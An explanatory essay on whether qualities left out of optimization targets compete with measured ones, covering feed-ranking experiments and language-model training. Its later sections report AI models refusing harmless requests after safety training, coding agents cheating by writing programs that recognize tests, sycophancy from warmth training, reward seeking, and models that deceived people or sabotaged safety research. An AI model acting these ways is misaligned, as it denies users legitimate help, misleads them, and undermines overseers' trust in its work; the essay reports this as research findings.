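If hostile posts bring a platform a lot of engagement, moving them down the feed should reduce engagement sharply. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. The users installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which flagged political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one randomly chosen group and added more of them to another group's feeds. Each of these groups had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same.

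Users who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and each true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to more than 4 degrees. While using the calmer feed, people reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the feed had no clear effect on their emotions after the experiment.

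The 2024 version of the paper reports no statistically significant change in time spent on X, visits, likes or reposts. The later version, published in *Science*, apparently found small drops in time and likes. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that people with the calmer feed spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports both drops. If so, a calmer feed lowers some measures of engagement and raises another. A platform that maximized time spent would have a reason to bring the hostile posts back, but one that maximized engagement per post would not.

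A larger and longer experiment found that a platform may not have to give up any of the time users spend on it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these rankings or to a control group. Some of the rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that were likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

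On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 SD. They also changed the time people spent on each site per day:

- Facebook: 22 seconds less
- Reddit: 12 seconds less
- X: 19 seconds more

Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is already at a point where it can do more good for society only by hurting its business. The result for X supports this, since one change reduced hostility and increased use. But it doesn't show that the two goals never compete on X, which may not have been at that point before the change. The extension also worked only on computers, so some people may have moved their browsing to or from their phones.

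The effect on hostility is also small, and it was one of only three significant effects among ten planned outcomes. A platform might achieve a larger effect than the experiment, which couldn't change what other people posted. If a whole platform adopted such a ranking, writers would have a reason to produce calmer posts, which would increase the supply of posts that are good in both ways.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes another experiment, an eight-week trial with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed showed roughly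 37% more moral outrage and political content before the 2024 election and nearly 80% more after it. Yet its users didn't post, like or share significantly more than the other groups. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed.

In this case, the omitted attribute got worse and the proxy didn't clearly improve. But the researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves, and a large company with years of data could probably get more engagement from the same posts. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not carry over to other platforms.

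### When the omitted attributes compete with each other

Showing a post that improves one outcome the objective omits can make another worse. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 SD but worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms by 0.068 SD. People may have found the news unpleasant, or missed the posts it replaced. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility almost as much, by 0.042 SD, and had no significant effect on people's experiences. Whether reducing hostility makes a feed less pleasant therefore seems to depend on which posts it shows.

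Milli and colleagues found a similar conflict when they simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted, out of the 20 or so they had collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the engagement-ranked feed did, and about as much towards the other side.

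Users had answered only yes, no or indifferent for each tweet, which meant that many tweets could tie for a place. The first simulation broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead favoured tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. This did not sacrifice users' stated preferences, because users wanted the tied tweets equally.

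Platforms may also be able to improve the accuracy of users' factual judgments by changing the ranking. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which one alternative ranking led people to judge facts more accurately than engagement-based ranking did. A second alternative increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases.

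### Clicks this week and visits next year

Platforms have known for years that a change can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues collected the evidence at a workshop of 18 people from industry and universities. Many participants had found that low-quality posts tended to get more engagement. Even so, most platforms gave weight to quality in their rankings, and participants generally believed that this kept users coming back. Three cases from before 2024 show the pattern:

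| What the platform did | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube began to count viewing time as well as clicks (2012) | fewer clicks | more users kept coming back |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less viewing time after three weeks | more viewing time than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from a test group's ranking | about 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | less activity overall after two years |

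Suppose a feed full of clickbait gets 10 clicks a week from each user, but 3% of its users leave every week. A better feed gets 9 clicks a week from each user, and 2% of its users leave every week. In the first two weeks, the clickbait feed gets 19.7 clicks per starting user and the better feed gets 17.8. The better feed's total passes the clickbait feed's in the 24th week, and after a year it is 293 clicks per starting user, compared with 265 for the clickbait feed.

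Quality therefore competes with clicks over two weeks but increases them over a year. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, so a team that looked only at clicks would reject the better feed. The company could remove this conflict by measuring for longer, even if clicks remained its only proxy.

The historical evidence is strongest for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show ads, which had the largest effects in the Facebook test. Users can often tell that such posts have wasted their time, so it makes sense that they would eventually leave. We can't infer from this that they would also leave over a harm they don't notice or one that falls on other people.

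Meta has since surveyed users in 18 countries about how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe training a model to predict the answers and using it to adjust the ranking of videos in a 14-day experiment. Visits per user rose by 0.03% and the rate of likes by 0.17%, while reports of bad content fell by about 1.4%. These changes are small, but engagement and quality improved together, without the early loss that YouTube and Facebook had seen. Bakhshi and colleagues say that two weeks is too short to show whether users benefit in the longer run.

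Their survey results also suggest a limit to what a longer horizon can protect. A model without survey answers predicted with 78% accuracy whether a user would return the next day. Adding the user's answer about returning raised this to 83%, but adding an answer about whether the video had been worth the user's time left it at 78%. People who gave high ratings on one question tended to give them on the other. But a company that maximizes return visits has a reason to show worthwhile videos only to the extent that they bring people back.

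### Hours taken from the rest of the day

A platform can also get around the shortage of places by keeping people for longer. If the ten posts' scores conflict, a user who stays for six posts instead of three can see H, I and J as well as A, B and C. Engagement rises from 27 to 33 and value from 6 to 33. Engagement and value no longer conflict inside the feed, but the user has spent twice as long on it, and that time has to come from other activities, which neither score counts.

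Ranking has a large effect on how long people stay. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a mostly chronological feed, tested in 2020, reduced average time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In an earlier Facebook test the loss was only 3% after ten days, but it was still growing when the test ended.

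Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though half of them used it for less than 20 minutes. A 20% cut, like the one on Facebook, would save the average participant about 9 minutes a day, or 53 hours a year.

People can't watch videos while asleep, so sleep competes with viewing time more directly than quality or calm does. Other activities compete less, because people can watch on a train or with friends. Some of a platform's extra minutes may also come from television or another platform. The harm to the user therefore depends on what the feed replaces, and an hour taken from sleep probably does more harm than an hour taken from another feed.

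The argument that feeds take time from sleep, work or company rests mostly on the fact that a day has only 24 hours, because the experiments on ranking provide little evidence for or against it. Cunningham and colleagues report how much time people spent on each platform, but not what they did with the time they saved. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, but their rankings changed daily use by less than half a minute per site, which is too little to test whether long hours on a feed do harm.

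A longer horizon offers less protection here than for quality. Someone who stays up late to watch videos may be tired the next day and still come back that evening. A platform has some interest in its users' working lives, because advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend. But if a user loses income, every company that sells to that person shares the loss, while the platform keeps all the extra viewing time.

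### Which attributes look zero-sum

Of the attributes the objective omits, time for sleep comes closest to being zero-sum with engagement, at least when engagement is measured in minutes of use. Freedom from clickbait looks zero-sum with engagement only over a few weeks. Users' wishes about political posts conflicted with engagement on Twitter in 2023, but the platform might have reduced the conflict by changing which actions it counted.

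The evidence is less clear on whether reducing hostility lowers engagement. Reducing it seems to slightly decrease time spent on Facebook but not on X, and on Bluesky the extra outrage brought no measurable engagement. These experiments made modest changes to existing feeds, so they can't rule out a sharper conflict under a system that had already found every way to raise engagement. A system that strictly maximized time on Facebook would reject the calmer feed to recover even 22 seconds per user per day.

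## Language models and coding agents

A single sentence in a chatbot's answer can be true, clear and kind at once, so these qualities don't compete for one place the way posts compete for the top of a feed. But the language models behind chatbots and coding agents still run on limited resources, and developers train them on scores that leave out much of what users want.

An attribute the score omits could share any of four resources with one it measures. To test whether the two compete, researchers would hold the shared resource fixed, raise one attribute, and see whether the best attainable level of the other falls.

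| Resource | What to hold fixed | What would show competition |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | the number of words | kinder answers have room for fewer facts |
| Computation per answer | the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model may write | a model that first checks a request for danger leaves more maths problems unfinished |
| Training steps and data | the examples and computation that go into training | swapping maths examples for safety examples lowers the best attainable maths score |
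| The network's capacity | the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network learns | a small network learns two skills less well together than apart, and a large one doesn't |

### Warmth and the length of an answer

In a 100-word reply, 30 words of sympathy leave 70 for facts. A model can avoid this tradeoff by writing a longer reply, which also scores higher if its evaluators prefer long answers. Wang and Huang call this length gaming. Longer replies take more of the reader's time, which the evaluation doesn't measure.

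Models can also become less reliable even when their answers have room for all the facts. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The rewrites had to convey empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, while keeping every fact, equation and piece of code, without running much longer than the originals. The models still became less reliable and more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

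The warm examples added sympathy without dropping facts, so competition for length is a poor explanation. The models may instead have learned the pattern from human writing, where people who comfort a friend often let a mistake pass. The instructions also asked for answers that validated users' feelings, and a model could easily extend that to their beliefs. If so, warmth and accuracy conflict only because of the habits the model has learned, since a reply can console someone about a diagnosis and still correct a false belief about the treatment.

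OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. The scarce resource here is influence, which rewards in a weighted sum always compete for, because raising one reward's weight reduces the others' share. The designer can reverse this by changing the weights, without more words or a larger network.

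### Time to reason

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and whoever runs them can cap how much they write. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed 5,000 tokens for the working and the answer together. Under that cap, a 200-token safety check would leave room for a maths problem that needs 2,000 tokens but not for one that needs 4,900, so the check would compete only with the longest problems. A direct test would lower the cap in stages and compare a model that makes the check with one that doesn't.

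More computation can improve both accuracy and robustness to attacks. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that the company's reasoning models usually resisted attacks better when they had longer to think, and longer thinking also tends to make answers more accurate. But experiments that increase computation don't show how accuracy and robustness trade off when the amount of computation is fixed.

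### The safety tax

Most of the evidence concerns training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, by training it further on a small set of 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. They went through the set five times. In one version, SafeChain, each response included a long chain of reasoning, while in the other, DirectRefusal, each had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The researchers then measured the model's average accuracy on three maths and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

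| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a safety tax and conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. In the table, each gain in one column comes with a loss in the other. But these results come from only two sets of examples, so they don't establish the best trade-off that anyone could achieve.

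One of their other results clearly falls short of the frontier and isn't a trade-off, because both measures got worse. With LIMO32B, a reasoning model built from the same original model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers became slightly more common, rising from 29.5% to 30.5%.

DirectRefusal also taught the model both to refuse and to reason in a few fixed words. Without a comparison model trained on the same short reasoning for harmless questions, we can't tell which of the two caused the damage.

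Xie and colleagues tested whether the wording of the examples was to blame. Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so their style is foreign to the model in training. Xie and colleagues had that model first rewrite the examples in its own words, then trained it on its own version. They used a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, which began with an average accuracy of 57.8% and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows what happened with three sets of safety examples:

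| Examples | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, model's own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With R1-ACT, the rewriting doubled the model's accuracy without changing its safety score. At least 21 points of the original accuracy loss therefore didn't come from a limit on how accurate the model could be at that level of safety. Accuracy was still 9 to 16 points below where it began, and this experiment can't show how much of that a better method would recover.

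Xie and colleagues also kept the number of training examples at 600 while gradually replacing DirectRefusal's wording with the model's own, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The paper reports 16.4% for what appears to be the same starting point in another experiment, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it is large either way. Because the number of examples was fixed, a shortage of them can't explain the lower scores.

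Learning to refuse takes very few examples. Ten were enough to raise the share of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the set they came from. A developer with room for 1,000 examples could use ten for refusals and the other 990 for other things.

### Conflict within a single training step

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, look for competition on a much smaller scale. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Let gₛ be the direction of change that improves safety fastest, and gᵣ the direction that improves reasoning fastest, each as a list with one number per parameter. A safety step of size η changes the reasoning score by about

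η⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, the two goals conflict at that step. Sun and colleagues then remove the part of the safety step that works against reasoning:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ.

Here ‖gᵣ‖ is the length of gᵣ. If the sum is zero or positive, they leave the step alone.

In a two-parameter model with gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−0.6, 0.8), the dot product of the two vectors is −0.6, so an ordinary safety step makes reasoning worse. The corrected step is (0, 0.8), which leaves reasoning unchanged apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. But safety now improves at only 64% of the original rate, so the conflict remains as slower progress on safety.

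The same geometry applies on the frontier, where no small training step can improve both goals. Such a step exists unless the two directions are exactly opposite, so on the frontier they must be exactly opposite, and the correction would cancel the whole safety step. When a method raises safety without lowering reasoning, the model must have started inside the frontier, but the frontier may still be close and the two goals may still compete.

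Sun and colleagues recognize that a severe conflict can remove most of the safety step, so they train on the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. But the correction protects only the kinds of reasoning that remain in the training data.

In a test with a model of 7 billion parameters, leaving out the correction lowered the maths score from 93.1% to 90.6% without making the model safer. With the full method, the model's average on five general tests was 64.8%, compared with 65.5% before training, but its score on one of them, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The training also included maths and programming problems, which might have raised the scores if the model had learned nothing about safety. The safety training may therefore have lowered the scores by more than a comparison with the starting model shows.

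### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request scores as perfectly safe on most of these measures. Maths tests don't reveal whether a model refuses harmless requests too often, because algebra questions don't sound dangerous. Researchers test for this with harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its skill at maths but became much less willing to help. They then added harmless requests to the training data and rewarded the model for recognizing and answering them:

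| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| Safety training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| Safety training with harmless requests added | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Xie and colleagues' ten examples had the same drawback. They taught the model to refuse, but it needed many more examples to learn when to refuse. In one test made up of harmless requests, the original model answered all of them, but after training on the ten examples it answered only 30% to 52%. After training on the full R1-ACT set of 959 examples, which includes some harmless requests, it answered 81%.

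This trade-off arises because the model can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose it rates each request's danger from 1 to 10, giving harmful requests 5 to 10 and harmless ones 1 to 6. If it refuses everything rated 5 or above, it stops every harmful request but also refuses some harmless ones. Raising the cut-off to 7 prevents those wrongful refusals but lets some harmful requests through. Every cut-off causes one error or the other until the model learns to rate all harmless requests below 5, when a cut-off of 5 avoids both. In the table, the added requests reduced wrongful refusals by 25 points and safety by only 3, which suggests that the model had learned to discriminate better rather than just becoming more lenient.

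### Room in the network

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that training on human preferences lowered small models' scores on standard tests but not large models'. We would expect this if small models had too little capacity to learn the preferred behavior without losing some of their other skills.

Later results fit that explanation less well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that preference training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model and left only a slight loss. A merged network has no more parameters than each of the originals, so most of the loss can't have come from having too few parameters. Huang and colleagues' model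 lost 31 points even with 32 billion parameters, so large models aren't guaranteed to avoid such losses either.

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B by freezing its parameters and learning a small correction to them. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, a correction of the size they used has 128,000 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the 16 million in the block. With examples in the model's own words, safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7% with no tax on accuracy, which rose slightly from 57.8% to 59.2%.

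Refusing harmful requests therefore seems to need very little of a network's capacity, probably because the model already knows which requests are harmful. A skill that requires a lot of new knowledge, such as fluency in a rare language, could need much more. Researchers could measure competition for capacity directly by teaching two such skills to networks of several sizes, separately and together, with plenty of data for both. If capacity is the scarce resource, the drop in performance from learning them together should shrink as the networks grow.

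### Replacing a twentieth of the training

Of these experiments, the one in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, comes closest to a test with a fixed training budget. The researchers gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning. One model received only the standard training data, while the other had 5% of that data replaced with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction.

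The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, safety and health advice, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three losses. The researchers also trained a version whose 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of cheating at programming. When they kept the mixed conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, so the gains came from what the training rewarded, not from the topics of the conversations.

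A model that learns to admit uncertainty about a medicine also becomes less likely to fake the result of a program. Training one trait seems to improve the other, much as reading lessons helped Indian pupils with social studies.

The 53 evaluations can't show what the missing 5% of training would have added to the model's other skills, although Jagadeesh and colleagues report that it followed instructions as well as before. Any loss may be too small to notice. If a skill grows with the square root of training, 5% less training lowers it by only about 2.5%. So even if training time is scarce, a developer could make a model much more honest with a barely visible loss elsewhere.

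In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with models whose parameters are public. They reproduced the main results on one, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve. If the second explanation is right, the joint gains depend partly on slack, as they may have among the Indian teachers, and should shrink as models improve.

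### Why larger models look better at everything

Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. They worried that developers could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The correlation also doesn't rule out competition between safety and capability.

Sun and colleagues' results show why. Each cell of this table gives the percentage of harmful requests a model handled safely, followed by its average score on the five general tests:

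| Parameters | No safety training | STAR-1 | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.9, 45.9 | 95.9, 43.5 | 99.4, 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 52.1, 65.5 | 99.0, 61.5 | 99.0, 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 76.7, 73.4 | 99.7, 68.7 | 100, 73.8 |

Among the models without safety training, safety and capability are strongly correlated because larger models have more of both. But training any one of these models on STAR-1 makes it safer and less capable. Comparing models of different sizes hides this trade-off, just as comparing households with different incomes hides the trade-off between spending on housing and on cars, since richer households spend more on both.

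SAVeR² reaches about the same level of safety as STAR-1 with a smaller loss of capability or none, so STAR-1's loss isn't the minimum either. Neither the correlation across model sizes nor the loss from one method shows how much capability must be given up for a given level of safety. To measure that, researchers need to start from one model, fix its training budget and compare the best methods they can find.

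The correlation can even have the opposite sign. Huang and colleagues compared three reasoning models built from the same original model, all with 32 billion parameters. The more accurate a model was on the science test, the more often it gave harmful answers:

| Model | Science accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 60.4% |

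Three models are far too few to establish a rule, but they show how much the answer depends on which models someone compares.

"Safety" also covers more than one quantity. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.11. A model that does well on a test for deception may do badly on one for sycophancy, so greater general capability could easily go with better scores on one and worse scores on the other.

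### Coding agents and the tests they have to pass

The tests that programs have to pass omit much of what makes a program good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared whether code passes automated tests with whether the software's maintainers would accept it, and the results often differ. The coding agents in *SpecBench* likewise did better on the tests they could see than on those they couldn't.

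These gaps show that the tests are incomplete, but not that writing readable or reliable code competes with passing them. A maintainer who rejects a program for its confusing variable names can rename them without making any test fail. The agent would need some extra tokens to do the same, so competition might appear under a tight token limit. An experiment could run an agent twice with the same token budget, asking it only to pass the tests in the first run and to satisfy a maintainer as well in the second. If it passes fewer tests in the second run, the two goals compete at that budget.

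Researchers sometimes give agents a task with no honest solution, such as a test that requires a wrong answer. An agent can then pass only by cheating, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test. Honesty and the test score are therefore zero-sum, however much time or computation the agent has. Jagadeesh and colleagues' health-only training raised the score for avoiding such cheating from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher is better. The agent must have passed fewer tests as a result, which is what its designers wanted.

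### Harms that spread without competition

Some training makes a model worse without freeing any resources. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Giving bad advice about marriage, for instance, doesn't increase a model's capacity to write insecure code. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, models in this line of research have given harmful advice, deceived people and sabotaged safety research.

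Both teams found that whether the harm spreads depends on what the trained behaviour seems to mean. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, it didn't spread when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Anthropic prevented most of the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, though the model still learned to cheat. Competition for capacity or training time can't explain these differences, because the models learned much the same behaviour either way. A common explanation is that training on bad behaviour teaches the model to act like a character who would behave that way.

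Jagadeesh and colleagues saw the same spread when they trained models to give bad medical advice. The score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 in a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in a model that had received the training in beneficial traits. The second model had also received a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which part of its training protected it.

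A trait can also spread because it tends to appear in the answers that training rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Give every possible answer a score m for how much of the trait it contains, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

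Cov(ω, m),

the covariance between the two. (The full equation has a second term, which is zero for any trait that depends only on the text.)

A hypothetical model answers half its questions correctly. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8. If 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones contain flattery, the overall share with flattery rises from 50% to 54%, although the reward doesn't measure flattery. The same step would reduce that share if flattery were more common in wrong answers, and leave it unchanged if flattery were equally common in both.

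Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model learning arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right across training runs, from 10% to 90%. They measured how much wrong hints swayed the model on 512 other questions, and the equation closely predicted how this changed during training.

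An omitted attribute that people value can decline in the same way, if the answers that earn rewards happen to have less of it. This would look like competition, but people could fix it by changing the training questions so that the omitted and rewarded attributes no longer go together. If the two attributes did compete, people would have to give up some of one or find more of the resource. The model's probabilities of giving different answers must add up to 1, so answers compete for probability, much as posts compete for places in a feed, but attributes needn't compete because one answer can have several.

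Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related method for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model suggests that more varied training makes an AI more likely to learn to seek reward, which means working out what earns reward in each task and aiming for that. Even if this strategy is very rare at first, it can outcompete others if training is varied enough.

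If all 1,000 steps of a training run concern one task, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick gets ten chances, while a strategy that works on every task still gets 1,000. The tricks and the general strategy compete for the limited training steps, but the measured and omitted attributes do not. Seeking reward could harm an attribute the reward omits or leave it unaffected, depending on what earns the reward.

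### Which settings look zero-sum

The cases differ enough that no single answer covers language models as a whole:

| Setting | How it looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and passing a test that has no honest solution | zero-sum | only cheating passes |
| Two rewards in one weighted sum | zero-sum in influence | more weight for one leaves a smaller share for the other |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | zero-sum for a model with a fixed ability to tell them apart | better judgment improves both |
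| Truthfulness about health and honesty in programming | jointly produced | training one improved the other with the same total computation |
| Cheating on programming tasks and wider misconduct | jointly produced harms | the harm spreads without freeing any resource |
| Warmth and accuracy | not yet tested at a fixed budget | the known loss occurred without a shortage of words |
| Safety checks and long reasoning | not yet tested at a fixed budget | the answer probably depends on the cap |
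| Passing tests and writing code that maintainers accept | not yet tested at a fixed budget | the known gaps show only that tests are incomplete |
| Two demanding skills in a small network | not yet tested at a fixed budget | learning to refuse needs too little capacity to be a good test |

Safety training and reasoning are hard to place in the table. In the first experiments, they looked close to zero-sum, but better methods have since removed most of the loss in reasoning, and sometimes all of it, at the same level of safety. Those methods worked on models that were still inside the frontier, meaning they could improve on one without getting worse on the other. Once a developer has used up those gains, further safety could reduce reasoning, but none of these experiments has tested a model at that point.
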